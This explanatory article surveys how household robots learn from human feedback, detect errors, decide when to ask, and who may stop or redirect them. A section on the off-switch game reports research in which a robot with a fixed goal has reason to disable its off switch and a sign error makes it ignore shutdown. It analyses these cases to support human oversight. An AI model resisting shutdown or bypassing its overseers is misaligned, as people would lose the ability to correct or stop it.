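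The effect of this generosity depends on the method. A COACH robot can cope with a steady surplus of praise, because a bonus that is the same for every action cancels out on average, but it will learn incorrectly if people console it after its worst attempts. Complaints drive a TAMER robot to try something new, so if the resident always mildly praises the choice of the table, the table's score never falls below that of the untested rack.

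Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the simulated robot so that people could give it guidance separately from judgement, and a second group of users taught it significantly better on several measures. A household robot that understands speech can get guidance from words, but it still has to recognise that "good, good, yes" may refer to where its hand is heading.

People also complain about actions that have not happened yet, as when they scold a child or a dog for what it is clearly about to do. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* starts from this observation and redesigns TAMER so that a robot can learn from feedback on an action it intends but has not yet carried out. In a kitchen, the robot could learn from a shout before it ruins a laptop, provided it shows its intentions early enough for someone to object.

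### Reactions nobody meant for the robot

Many residents will wince, laugh or say "oh no" to whoever is next to them rather than praise or scold the robot. To find out what people do when no researcher is watching, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. The arm took orders on a touch screen, and the researchers had it make occasional mistakes, such as brewing without a capsule. Forty-nine people used it in 39 sessions, 13 of which involved groups, and experienced 43 errors.

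All but one of the errors (97.67%) drew a visible or audible reaction. For 25 of them (58.14%), somebody volunteered information beyond the fact that something was wrong. One person suggested that a cup had failed because the arm had not pressed hard enough to puncture the pod. A remark like that is much more useful to a robot than a frown, because it gives the cause and implies the remedy.

The trouble is that people also react when nothing is wrong. The table compares how often some reactions occurred.

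| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of sessions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, since an initial reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds and a session more than five minutes. Even so, a smile by itself is clearly useless for detecting errors. A grimace is a reliable sign of an error, but relying on it alone would miss four errors in five. The most informative signal was people reaching in to help, but the robot could only treat a hand in its workspace as a hazard and pause. Because it did not recognise the help, some of these attempts led to new errors.

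The mean reaction time was 18.81 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.56, so a few people took very long to react and pulled up the average. The typical reaction was probably much quicker. Some of the slow people may have been looking at their phones, which happened in 38% of sessions. A household robot could perform several actions during such delays, so it could not reliably tell from timing alone which action a person was reacting to.

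Groups volunteered information on 22 of 23 errors, while people on their own did so on 3 of 20. This difference matters for homes, because a robot in a family kitchen could learn a lot by listening, but one that helps somebody who lives alone will mostly get silence. Repeat visitors also tended to walk away or look at their phones, an early sign of declining feedback.

In an earlier laboratory study, *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that acted on such reactions immediately while helping people assemble a bench and pack boxes. Software extracted facial muscle movements from video and classified whether each moment showed a possible reaction to an error. If more than half of a four-second window looked like a reaction, and the arm had moved within the last three seconds, the arm paused and asked something like "Is everything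 going according to plan?" Ambiguous remarks could trigger the same question. If the person said all was well, the system became less sensitive for a while.

Fourteen people used this arm, and fourteen others used one that waited for them to report errors.

| | Arm that watches and asks | Arm that waits for a report |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to detect an error, assembly | 8.98 s | 11.22 s |
| Average time to detect an error, packing | 4.78 s | 6.74 s |
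| Share of errors it detected from reactions, assembly | 38.5% | – |
| Share of errors it detected from reactions, packing | 53.8% | – |

The watching arm detected every error, some from people's reactions and the rest from their spoken reports. Part of the time saved came from people reporting errors sooner to an arm that had shown it might ask about them. In the packing task, the arm took 5.44 seconds to detect errors from reactions, while spoken reports took 4.04 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant had not planned to report an error, doubting that the robot could fix it, until the arm asked.

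The method would probably work less well in a home. The study counted only errors that participants said they had noticed, and each person met the robot once and was working with it rather than scrolling on a phone. Stiber and colleagues do not report how often the arm paused for no reason. Participants apparently did not mind the extra questions, but they might over months of daily chores. Even the faster average of about five seconds is too slow to save a laptop from a moving mug, so reactions are better suited to keeping one error from leading to the next.

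Some people show no visible reaction to a robot's mistakes. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (2016) describes participants who kept the same posture and expression through all of a robot's attempts at a dance, including the failures. A robot that takes a calm face as approval will learn from such a resident that its mistakes are fine. The software should treat the absence of a reaction as no information, as TAMER does with silence.

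### Brain signals

When people notice an error, their brains produce a distinctive electrical response, the error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. The response is involuntary, so even a person with a blank expression would produce it. In *Correcting robot mistakes in real time using EEG signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017) decoded this response live to correct a Baxter robot that was choosing between two objects. The participants came from the general population and had not been trained or screened.

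The main weakness of "bad" as a signal is that it doesn't identify the right choice. With only two objects, rejecting one identifies the other, but a kitchen has far more. The software also had to be trained on each person. Murnane (2017) reports in *Robot Makes Mistake, Human Notices And Does Nothing* that each of the 12 observers watched 200 reaches, 190 of which were used to train a personal classifier.

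Later work reduces that burden. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, 2025) used classifiers trained in advance to speed up a seven-jointed robot arm's learning as it reached around obstacles. The method also worked for people whose data had not been used to train the classifiers. Oklahoma State University's *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026) describes an electrode cap, still in development, that lets a remotely controlled robot slow down, stop or hand back control when its operator notices a mistake. An operator might wear one for a shift, but a resident is unlikely to put one on to have the dishes done, unless a disability makes speech and movement difficult.

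### What constant watching costs in privacy

A robot can detect a wince only if a camera is pointed at the person's face at that moment. The laboratory system used a microphone and two cameras, placed so that the participant was always in view. It sent the audio to Microsoft's cloud service for transcription and used GPT-4 to interpret the text. A similar robot in a home would keep a camera on its residents' faces whenever it worked and send what they said to outside companies.

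Much of the speech the system collected would have nothing to do with the robot. Only about half of the 732 sentences people spoke around the coffee robot concerned the robot or its task, and groups produced 4.18 irrelevant sentences a minute. At that rate, a family would give the system about 250 irrelevant sentences an hour, including arguments, medical news and remarks about the neighbours.

The coffee-robot researchers limited this by taping a line on the floor around the recording area, putting up signs, keeping only recordings of people who had given written consent, and leaving passers-by's speech out of the analysis. These measures would be hard to apply in a home. People can't stay behind a taped line in their own kitchen, and children and dinner guests haven't consented to being recorded.

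Several design choices would reduce the loss of privacy. The robot could analyse faces on its own computer, keep only the result "possible error", and delete the video within seconds. It could also switch the analysis off when it is not moving, since the laboratory system ignored reactions more than three seconds after a movement. But the maker might want the recordings for retraining, which gives it a commercial reason to keep them. A camera worn by one person would at least avoid monitoring everyone else, but such equipment is easily disturbed. *Why the face?* (2025) had to exclude 5 of 30 participants, some because large earrings shook the image or the neck-worn camera sat badly.

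Stored brain recordings carry a further risk because they might identify the people who produced them. Hemanth Manjunatha, who leads the Oklahoma project, calls people's brain signals "as unique as fingerprints", though he means that each user needs some calibration.

For most homes, the sensible default is to leave face and speech monitoring off until a resident turns it on, and to have the robot show clearly when it is on. With monitoring off, the robot can still ask "Is that right?" after a doubtful step.

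## Having the robot ask before it makes a mistake

If a robot asks before it puts a wet mug on a laptop, the resident can prevent the damage with one word and doesn't have to be watching. The drawback is that many of its questions will interrupt the resident about steps that would have gone well anyway.

A robot that waits for corrections interrupts nobody, but people can be slow to speak up even when they know something is wrong. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), 20 people did an assembly task with a robot. They took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for help after realising that they needed it, and two never asked. Asking for help is not the same as correcting a robot, but if corrections were equally slow, a robot working at the pace of Figure's dishwasher run would perform about 30 more actions before being corrected.

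### How KnowNo decides when to ask

The usual starting point for robots that ask is KnowNo, the method presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a resident says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes four plausible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software uses the probability the model gives to each option's letter as its confidence in that option.

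The model may be overconfident, so KnowNo does not take the numbers at face value. Somebody first collects example situations and labels the correct step in each. The software checks how much confidence the model gave to those correct steps and sets a threshold:

score of an example = 1 − confidence in its correct step

q = the k-th smallest score, where k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

keep every step whose confidence is at least 1 − q

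N is the number of examples and ε is the failure rate the designer accepts. With 19 examples and ε = 0.15, k is 20 × 0.85 = 17. If the 17th smallest score is 0.78, the software keeps every step with a confidence of at least 0.22.

Suppose the model gives 0.46 to the plastic bowl, 0.29 to the metal bowl, and 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05 to the other options. Only the two bowls reach the 0.22 cutoff, so the robot asks which one the resident means. If the resident had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given that step 0.81. The other steps would then share the remaining 0.19, so none could reach the cutoff and the robot would go ahead without asking.

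The 85% is 17 out of 20. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, the software's confidence in the correct step is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions below, between or above its confidence in theirs. In the lowest three positions, the confidence is under the threshold and the software wrongly drops the correct step. In the other 17, the software keeps the correct step, and the robot either carries it out or offers it to the resident.

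An unlucky set of examples can still produce a threshold that is too high. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and lowered the threshold slightly, so that the promised rate would hold with 99% probability for their particular set. For jobs with several steps, they scored each example by its least confident step, so that the promised rate covers the whole job.

KnowNo was tested on a wheeled robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%. The planner chose an acceptable step in 87% of trials, and the robot asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which added up the model's raw confidences until they passed a cutoff, needed help in 81% of trials to do as well. When the robot never asked for help, the planner chose an acceptable step in 62% of trials.

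### What the guarantee leaves out

The robot in the office kitchen completed the task in only 76% of trials, although its plan was right in 87%. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of step and assumes the arm can carry it out.

It also assumes that the planner has an accurate list of the objects in the room. The robot asks only when its software detects a possible mistake. If the camera software lists a closed laptop as a grey tray, "put the mug on the tray" may be the only step the planner keeps, and the robot will not ask.

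The guarantee also stops holding when a home differs from the calibration examples. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its examples in the home by asking residents what they meant. Labelling 400 examples took the researchers about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer jobs, which is a lot to expect of a new owner. Even with perfect examples, 85% is an average over situations. A robot could reach it by being right about nearly all cutlery and wrong about half the medicines, so a maker who cares about the medicines would have to calibrate on them separately.

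The person's answers also have to be right. If the robot asks in 67% of cases and the resident answers wrongly 5% of the time, the success rate drops by up to 3.4 percentage points. That drop is tolerable when an attentive adult is answering, but wrong answers may be far more common when someone calls "yes, fine" from the next room.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks, since a robot that always asks would satisfy it. In a test where a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's partly hidden preferences, KnowNo asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. At that rate, a 61-step job like Figure's dishwasher run would produce about 35 questions. The researchers made the sorting ambiguous on purpose, so ordinary chores should need fewer questions.

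Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested in *AmbiK* whether such methods trigger questions at the right moments. They wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ in one detail, such as "pour it into a ceramic mug" and "pour it into a mug" when there is also a glass mug. A good method should trigger a question about which mug to use, but not about whether to wash vegetables for a salad. KnowNo and two related methods mostly triggered questions about everything or about nothing, and usually could not tell the two instructions in a pair apart. Having the language model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" often worked better. The language models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

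A fairer comparison allows every method the same number of questions. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) does this for robots that must identify the object a person is referring to. Both versions of its method were more accurate than KnowNo at every question limit.

### When the robot may not be able to do the job

Asking "Which bowl?" doesn't help if the arm can't pick up either bowl. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) lets the robot request a takeover as well as act or ask. The policy proposes ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts how each would end. One AI model describes those endings in words, and another chooses among them, with "none of the above" on the list. A threshold calibrated on 80 situations determines which options remain. The robot acts if one ending remains, asks if several do, and requests a takeover if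 only "none of the above" is left.

In a test where a real arm put a cup in one of two bins, people supplied 6% of the steps when the robot asked them questions, 10% when a person watched and took over at will, and 16% when the robot asked for a takeover whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step, but answering a question takes a person much longer than the robot takes to move one step, so the real reduction in people's effort is smaller.

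Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a small network to predict how far a VLA's next movement would be from an expert's. When the prediction exceeds a threshold, the expert supplies the movement. They set the threshold by testing many values on complete simulated tasks instead of single choices. They discarded the values that had not clearly met the target and kept the one that needed the expert least often.

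The statistical test for "clearly" is strict. Suppose the designer accepts 20% failures, tries ten thresholds with 100 runs each, and wants at most a 5% chance of approving any threshold that fails more often than that. A threshold then passes only if it fails in nine runs or fewer. A robot that really failed 20% of the time would do that well in about 0.2% of such tests, but it would have ten or fewer failures too often to rule out luck.

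Across three VLAs, average success rose by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points, and the robot asked for help at 21% to 49% of its decision points. The VLA that asked most often improved from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often but at random moments raised its success only to 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing when to ask. But the expert it asked was another trained policy, which doesn't get tired or bored as a resident would. A resident who had to steer the arm at half of its decision points might save little effort compared with doing the chore. The robot needed less help as it stored the expert's movements, but each addition to its memory required recalibration with new trial runs.

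### The off-switch game: why asking pays

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) do account for this in *The Off-Switch Game*, which models whether a robot has a reason to leave its own off switch working. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't reach the goal once switched off. In their model, the robot tries to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. For a household robot, this last option amounts to asking first.

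Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the resident. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot first asks someone who always judges correctly, it acts only when the action is good, so asking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average.

Real people make mistakes. If the resident lets through 10% of bad actions and blocks 2% of good ones, asking is worth

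0.5 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.10 × 6 = 4.6

Asking is still 2.6 better than acting, so the robot should ask unless the burden of interrupting the resident is greater than 2.6. The table shows the same calculation for a more confident robot.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a perfect judge | Ask the fallible resident | Gain from asking the resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 5.00 | 4.60 | 2.60 |
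| 80% | 6.80 | 8.00 | 7.72 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 9.20 | 9.50 | 9.28 | 0.08 |
| 98% | 9.68 | 9.80 | 9.59 | −0.09 |

When the robot's action is more than about 96% likely to be right, asking this resident does harm even if the interruption itself counts for nothing, because wrongly blocking good actions loses more than blocking bad ones saves. If an interruption counts as −1, the robot should stop asking at about 79%. Both limits rise with the stakes. If the bad outcome were −60, a ruined laptop instead of a spilled drink, asking would be worth the interruption up to about 98%.

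Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person judges perfectly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Their example of a bad judge is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

### Objections to the off-switch argument

The most serious objection to the argument is that it assumes the robot's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate. A robot that is wrongly certain will calculate no benefit from asking. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot will ignore even a person's first order if the order makes no sense under any of the preferences it considers possible. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a wrong plus or minus sign in the robot's representation of the person's goals is enough to make it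 disregard a shutdown command. A household robot has the same problem on a small scale if its designers never thought of antique tables or if it mistakes a laptop for a tray. The emergency stop should therefore never depend on the robot's estimate of whether stopping is a good idea.

The person also has to know enough to judge. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a robot of this kind provably obeys a shutdown request, including that the person never requests one needlessly and that the robot knows everything the person has observed. In a home, the resident may know that the tablecloth is an heirloom when the robot doesn't, and the robot may be alone in the room with the mug. The robot can help an absent resident judge by including what it sees in the question. "Shall I put the wet mug on the flat grey thing next to the keyboard?" is more likely to alert the resident to a laptop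 at risk than "Shall I put the mug down?"

The original calculations for people who make mistakes assumed convenient probability curves. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their own game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn what it needs elsewhere might have a reason to bypass the person.

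Their game also treats attention as free. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a price for asking and another for stepping in. In its simplest case the robot should ask if

chance that the person would object × (loss avoided − cost of stepping in) > cost of asking

In the coin-flip example, if stepping in reduces the resident's benefit by 1, the left side is 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 2.5. The person in this version can also approve a proposal without examining it, in which case the question is a burden with no benefit. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an earlier model of the same kind, the software learns from experience when to act and when to ask.

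### How many questions, and when

How disruptive a question is depends partly on how recently the robot asked the last one. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses this in a rule for when to ask. The penalty for interrupting is highest straight after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks only when its uncertainty about the person's goal, from 0 (certain) to 1 (no idea), is greater than the current penalty.

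Suppose the penalty for asking falls from 1 to 0.3 over a minute, and the robot gives one of four goals a 70% chance and the others 10% each. Its uncertainty is then 0.68, so it waits about 28 seconds before asking. That delay is fine when the choice is between two bowls, but a mug that is already moving would reach the laptop long before the robot asked. A rule for homes should let the robot ask sooner when a mistake would do serious damage. The off-switch calculation can do this because it includes the size of the loss.

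Many questions are not urgent, such as whose cup this is, what it is for and where it belongs. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied such questions in *EgoAsk*. Eighteen people wearing smart glasses each tidied five everyday objects in each of three rounds in a simulated home. In one round, they taught the robot whatever they thought it needed to know. In another, the robot asked questions while they tidied, and in the third it saved its questions until they had finished. It asked at most three questions per object.

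Overall workload did not differ significantly between the rounds, but the kind of effort did. When participants decided for themselves what to teach, they rated the burden of working out what was missing at 4.67 on a seven-point scale, against 2.72 and 2.87 when the robot asked. One said that an object's usual place and use were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own". Participants rated questions during the task as somewhat more disruptive than questions afterwards (3.20 against 2.28), though the evidence for this difference is weak. Questions afterwards made them think back to what they had been doing. Eleven of the 18 preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred no questions.

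The participants were 19 to 33 years old and each spent about an hour in the laboratory. Answering fifteen questions about five objects may be fun the first time but become unbearable if it happens every evening. Some participants wanted to choose which questions to answer or to put them off, and a household robot should allow both. It can also interrupt people less by asking for a rule ("Do wet mugs always go on the rack?") instead of asking about every mug.

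### Alerts to a busy supervisor

The best recent evidence that a robot can learn when to ask comes from an outdoor study, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people each supervised a four-legged Spot robot for three ten-minute sessions as it explored unfamiliar ground. They also had to check whether objects in the robot's photographs were labelled correctly, so they could not watch it constantly. When the robot got stuck, they could guide it by placing a marker on a map.

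In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed a fixed rule, alerting the person when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third it used a policy that had learned, from 134 simulated missions, to alert the person when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to work.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
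|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help that led to progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating (higher is worse) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives about nine wasted alerts per session under the fixed rule and four under the learned policy, so most of the alerts the learned policy dropped were useless. Workload was highest with no alerts, because people had to keep checking on the robot themselves. This is good evidence that a few well-chosen alerts are less tiring than none for somebody responsible for the robot. Ratings of trust and of the alerts' usefulness did not differ significantly, so a maker that relied on customer ratings might not notice the improvement.

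The participants were there to supervise, and even the learned policy alerted them about once a minute. Few people at home would accept that while cooking or on the phone. Unlike a robot stuck behind a rock, a household robot may also be unable to wait for an answer, for example when it is holding a full pan.

### Showing the next movement in advance

A robot can also give people a chance to object without asking them anything. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave an operator a headset that draws the robot hand's planned path in the air, up to 1.5 seconds ahead. If the path looks wrong, the operator squeezes a trigger, steers the arm, and lets go when the new path looks right. The display updates every half second, so the operator always sees at least one second ahead. One second is barely enough for a person who needs 0.7 seconds to notice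 a problem and 0.3 to act, and it is not enough for anyone who is looking elsewhere.

The researchers used these early takeovers to retrain robots on four real tasks, including folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot. With five sessions of corrections per condition, success averaged 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for a standard method that learned from takeovers without a preview. For a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%.

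However, besides adding the preview, the new method learned from the movements the operator had rejected. When the researchers kept the standard training method and added only the preview, the success rate was unchanged on one task, fell from 48% to 40% on another, and rose on the other two, from 24% to 28% and from 20% to 36%. With 25 trials per figure, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

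The clearest benefit of stepping in early was that robots learned to make fewer recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Robots that had learned from late takeovers made 214 of these unneeded movements in 120 successful runs, compared with 21 for robots that had learned from early takeovers.

This equipment suits a remote operator better than a resident. In a household, the robot can instead say what it is about to do, such as "I'm putting the mug on the grey tray", and pause for a second before it moves. The resident need only reply if something sounds wrong. Unlike a threshold, the announcement also works when the robot is confidently mistaken. But announcing all 61 steps of a dishwasher run would be intolerable, so announcements are better kept for steps that would be hard to undo.

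### Questions that nobody answers

Some people also stop responding. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot prompted people to stand up and move during breaks. Fewer of them stood up immediately in the second session than in the first, and fewer stayed active. The novelty may have worn off, people may have felt less need to be polite, or they may have noticed that the robot never reacted to what they did. A household robot would have far more than two sessions in a month. Jiang, Paris and colleagues acknowledge that real users may delay or ignore alerts, which their simulated users answered at once.

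The off-switch numbers indicate how many questions people can ignore before the robot would do better to act without asking. Suppose the robot does nothing when nobody answers, so an ignored question is worth 0. When the action is equally likely to be right or wrong, asking is worth 4.6 if answered, against 2 for acting, so asking is still better with up to 57% of questions ignored. When the robot is 80% sure, asking is better only if people ignore fewer than 12%. Questions about fairly safe steps are therefore the first to drop, and they are also the most likely to make people stop listening.

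In any case, the robot needs a plan for when nobody answers. Acting on its best guess is worth more than doing nothing in both examples, but in a kitchen there is usually a better option than either. The robot can put the mug back in the sink, carry on with the plates and ask again when the resident comes in. It should not count silence as approval, just as it should not count a calm face as approval.

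## Deciding who may correct the robot: residents, visitors and remote operators

A household robot needs rules about whose signals count. If it asks "Shall I put the mug on the grey tray?" in a busy kitchen, the answer may come from a four-year-old, a dinner guest or the television, rather than from someone with a say in where the mug goes. The rules should be stricter for signals with longer-lasting effects. Anyone should be able to stop the robot, fewer people should be able to redirect it, and very few should be able to change how it behaves in future.

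### Why anyone should be able to stop it

A needless stop delays the dishes, but ignoring a justified request to stop may lead to a scald or a trapped hand. If ignoring a justified request does as much harm, on average, as 500 needless stops, the robot should stop for an unknown voice even if only about one such request in 500 is justified.

There is reason to let anyone stop the robot, because a small child or a guest may be the only person who can see the cat behind its feet. Small children will also shout "stop" for fun. A burglar could stop the robot too, but would gain little from it standing still.

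This argument assumes that stopping is harmless, but it can be dangerous when the robot is helping someone out of a chair. A "stop" from the television must not make the robot let go, or freeze with the person half standing. It should keep its grip and lower them back into the seat. A child who stops the robot thirty times in an evening is a nuisance, but the robot should still stop each time, and an adult should be able to restart it easily.

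Restarting a robot should require more authority than stopping it. If a guest stops the robot because a toddler has crawled behind it, an owner who taps "resume" on a phone in another city doesn't know the child is there. Someone in the room should confirm the restart, and after an emergency stop that person should be standing next to the robot.

### Who may redirect it, and who may teach it

Redirecting a robot can make it do something worse than what it was already doing. A child may ask it for the bread knife, or a stranger outside may tell it to open the front door. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise in *NEO Home Robot* that 1X's humanoid will open doors for guests from its first day.

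Whether someone may correct the robot depends on what the instruction is about as well as who gives it. A guest shouldn't tell the robot to rearrange the cupboards but can reasonably tell it "not my coat" or "keep away from me".

Deciding who may correct the robot is harder when it gives personal care. People should be able to refuse something done to their own body, even if they have no other authority over the robot. Suppose a daughter has set the robot to wash her father's arm every morning. If he says "no" today and she tells it through the app to carry on, the robot should stop, though she can still decide about the cleaning and the shopping. His refusal may be bad for him, and with dementia he may refuse every morning, but then a person rather than the robot should decide what happens next, preferably in the room with him. Risky requests should require considerable authority, so the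 robot should not simply obey him if he asks for two extra sleeping tablets.

Lasting changes to the robot's behavior need the most care, because nobody may be watching when they take effect. A guest's instruction about one mug, by contrast, can lapse when the job is done.

| Who gives the signal | Stop | Redirect the current job | Change later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult resident | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a record that other residents can see and undo |
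| Child | Yes | Harmless requests, such as fetching a toy | No |
| Guest | Yes | Small requests, and anything about their own body or belongings | No |
| Person receiving care | Yes | Yes, except risky requests such as extra medicine | Yes, with the same exception |
| Visiting carer | Yes | Yes, but not over the refusal of the person receiving care | Care routines only |
| Unknown voice or television | Yes, as an ordinary stop | No | No |
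| Remote operator | Yes | Only in a session that a resident has allowed | Only through recordings the household has agreed to share |

### Telling one voice from another

To apply such a table to speech, the robot has to know who is talking. Speaker recognition software turns a few seconds of speech into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists it stored when each resident enrolled. It accepts the speaker if the match exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more residents.

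Suppose speaker recognition software rejects 5% of residents' sentences and mistakes a child for a parent 10% of the time. In a household that gives the robot 40 instructions a day, the robot would wrongly refuse about two, and a child who tried 20 forbidden instructions would get about two through. Background noise, a cold or a very short sentence makes errors more likely. "Stop" lasts well under a second, and a frightened person shouting it sounds little like the calm voice they recorded during setup. The robot should therefore obey "stop" without checking who is speaking.

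Voice recognition is weak security because a recording or an AI copy of a resident's voice may pass. It is good enough for deciding whose mug goes where, but unlocking the front door or changing a lasting rule should also require a code or a tap on a resident's phone. When the match is uncertain, the software should treat the speaker as a guest.

Speech from a television is easier to exclude. According to 1X, NEO's four microphones can together favour sound from one direction, so the software could discount speech from the corner where the television stands. It would then also discount the speech of a resident standing in front of the television. Jang and colleagues also write that NEO recognises when somebody is addressing it. That would filter out much of a dinner conversation, but not a child speaking to the robot.

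### When two residents disagree

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, gave a robot a series of checks to run before it obeyed an instruction. It checked whether it knew how to do the action, whether it was physically able to do it, both in general and at that moment, whether its social role obliged it to obey the speaker, and whether the action would break a rule. Their small humanoid refused to walk off the edge of a table until the person promised to catch it. The check on social role lets a robot refuse a stranger at the door, but it doesn't help when two adults who share a kitchen want the wet mugs in different places, since both of them pass.

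The simplest rule is to obey whoever spoke last, but if two people keep disagreeing about where a mug goes, the robot will move it back and forth. Instead, the robot can hold the mug and say, "Ana asked for the rack and Ben for the sink. Which should it be?" For later mugs, it can often keep separate preferences, putting Ana's on the rack and Ben's in the sink.

Some settings have to be the same for everybody. Suppose Ana wants the robot's hand to move at 20 centimetres a second in the kitchen and Ben wants 60. If the robot averages their requests, it moves at 40. Ben can get 60 by asking for 100, which gives Ana a reason to ask for 0. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) links this kind of problem to a theorem from voting theory. When there are more than two possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, every fixed rule for combining their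 wishes either lets one person dictate or gives somebody a reason to misstate what they want.

One way around the theorem is to have people do some of the work themselves. If they do enough of it, it is in their own interest to work in a way that shows their real preferences. In a home, the robot would learn from where Ana and Ben put mugs when they tidy up themselves, which probably reflects their preferences more honestly than what they tell it during an argument.

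An even simpler rule for a safety setting is to always take the slower of the two requested speeds. Ben then gains nothing by exaggerating, and Ana gets her 20 by asking for it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies when people may rank the options in any order, while Ana and Ben each have a favourite speed and like others less the further they are from it. The slower speed also suits a robot that carries hot drinks.

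### When a remote operator takes over

Remote operators have skills that residents lack, but no natural right to give orders in the residents' home. Robot makers differ on when an operator may step in.

1X's remote operators, whom the company calls Experts, work by appointment. Weave Robotics, which sells a laundry-folding robot called Isaac 0, uses much shorter takeovers. When the robot meets a difficult garment or makes a mistake it can't fix, a specialist corrects it for 5 to 10 seconds and hands control back, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. Weave's newer Isaac 1 also works alone by default, and an operator steps in when needed, according to Fox News. Tau Robotics, which hires out humanoid cleaners in San Francisco, has technicians in virtual-reality goggles supervise the robots as they work, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to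 scrub your kitchen*.

Of these arrangements, only Tau's could protect a laptop from an unexpected wet mug, because a person is already watching. Help by appointment would come hours too late, and a short takeover happens only if the robot notices that something is wrong.

Short takeovers are cheap because one operator can serve many robots, but sharing an operator creates a queue. If requests arrive at random and all take the same time, the average wait is

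wait = load × length of a correction / (2 × (1 − load))

where load is the share of the time that the operator is busy. With 10-second corrections and an operator who is busy half the time, a robot waits 5 seconds on average. At 90% it waits 45 seconds. That is harmless with a half-folded shirt but not with a pan of hot oil, and a maker that wants to save on wages will push the load up.

### What 1X promises about Expert Mode

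1X lists a "Scheduled Expert Mode" for its NEO robot, in which an employee "can remotely supervise its actions at scheduled times". Owners can also list the harder tasks they want operators to do, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. When Notebookcheck described the robot, 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous, so it is hard to predict how often an owner would need a session.

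According to SMARTmania, the owner has to admit the operator at the start of a booked session, by voice or in the app. If the robot accepts a spoken "yes" from anyone, a child could admit a stranger.

While a remote operator is connected to 1X's NEO robot, the light rings in place of its ears turn blue, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The article adds that the operator sees and hears the home and that owners can end a task at any time. The light is a good idea, but a visitor has to know what blue means, and 1X's order page says only that the rings show the robot's "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)". A spoken announcement such as "Somebody from 1X is now steering me" would be clearer.

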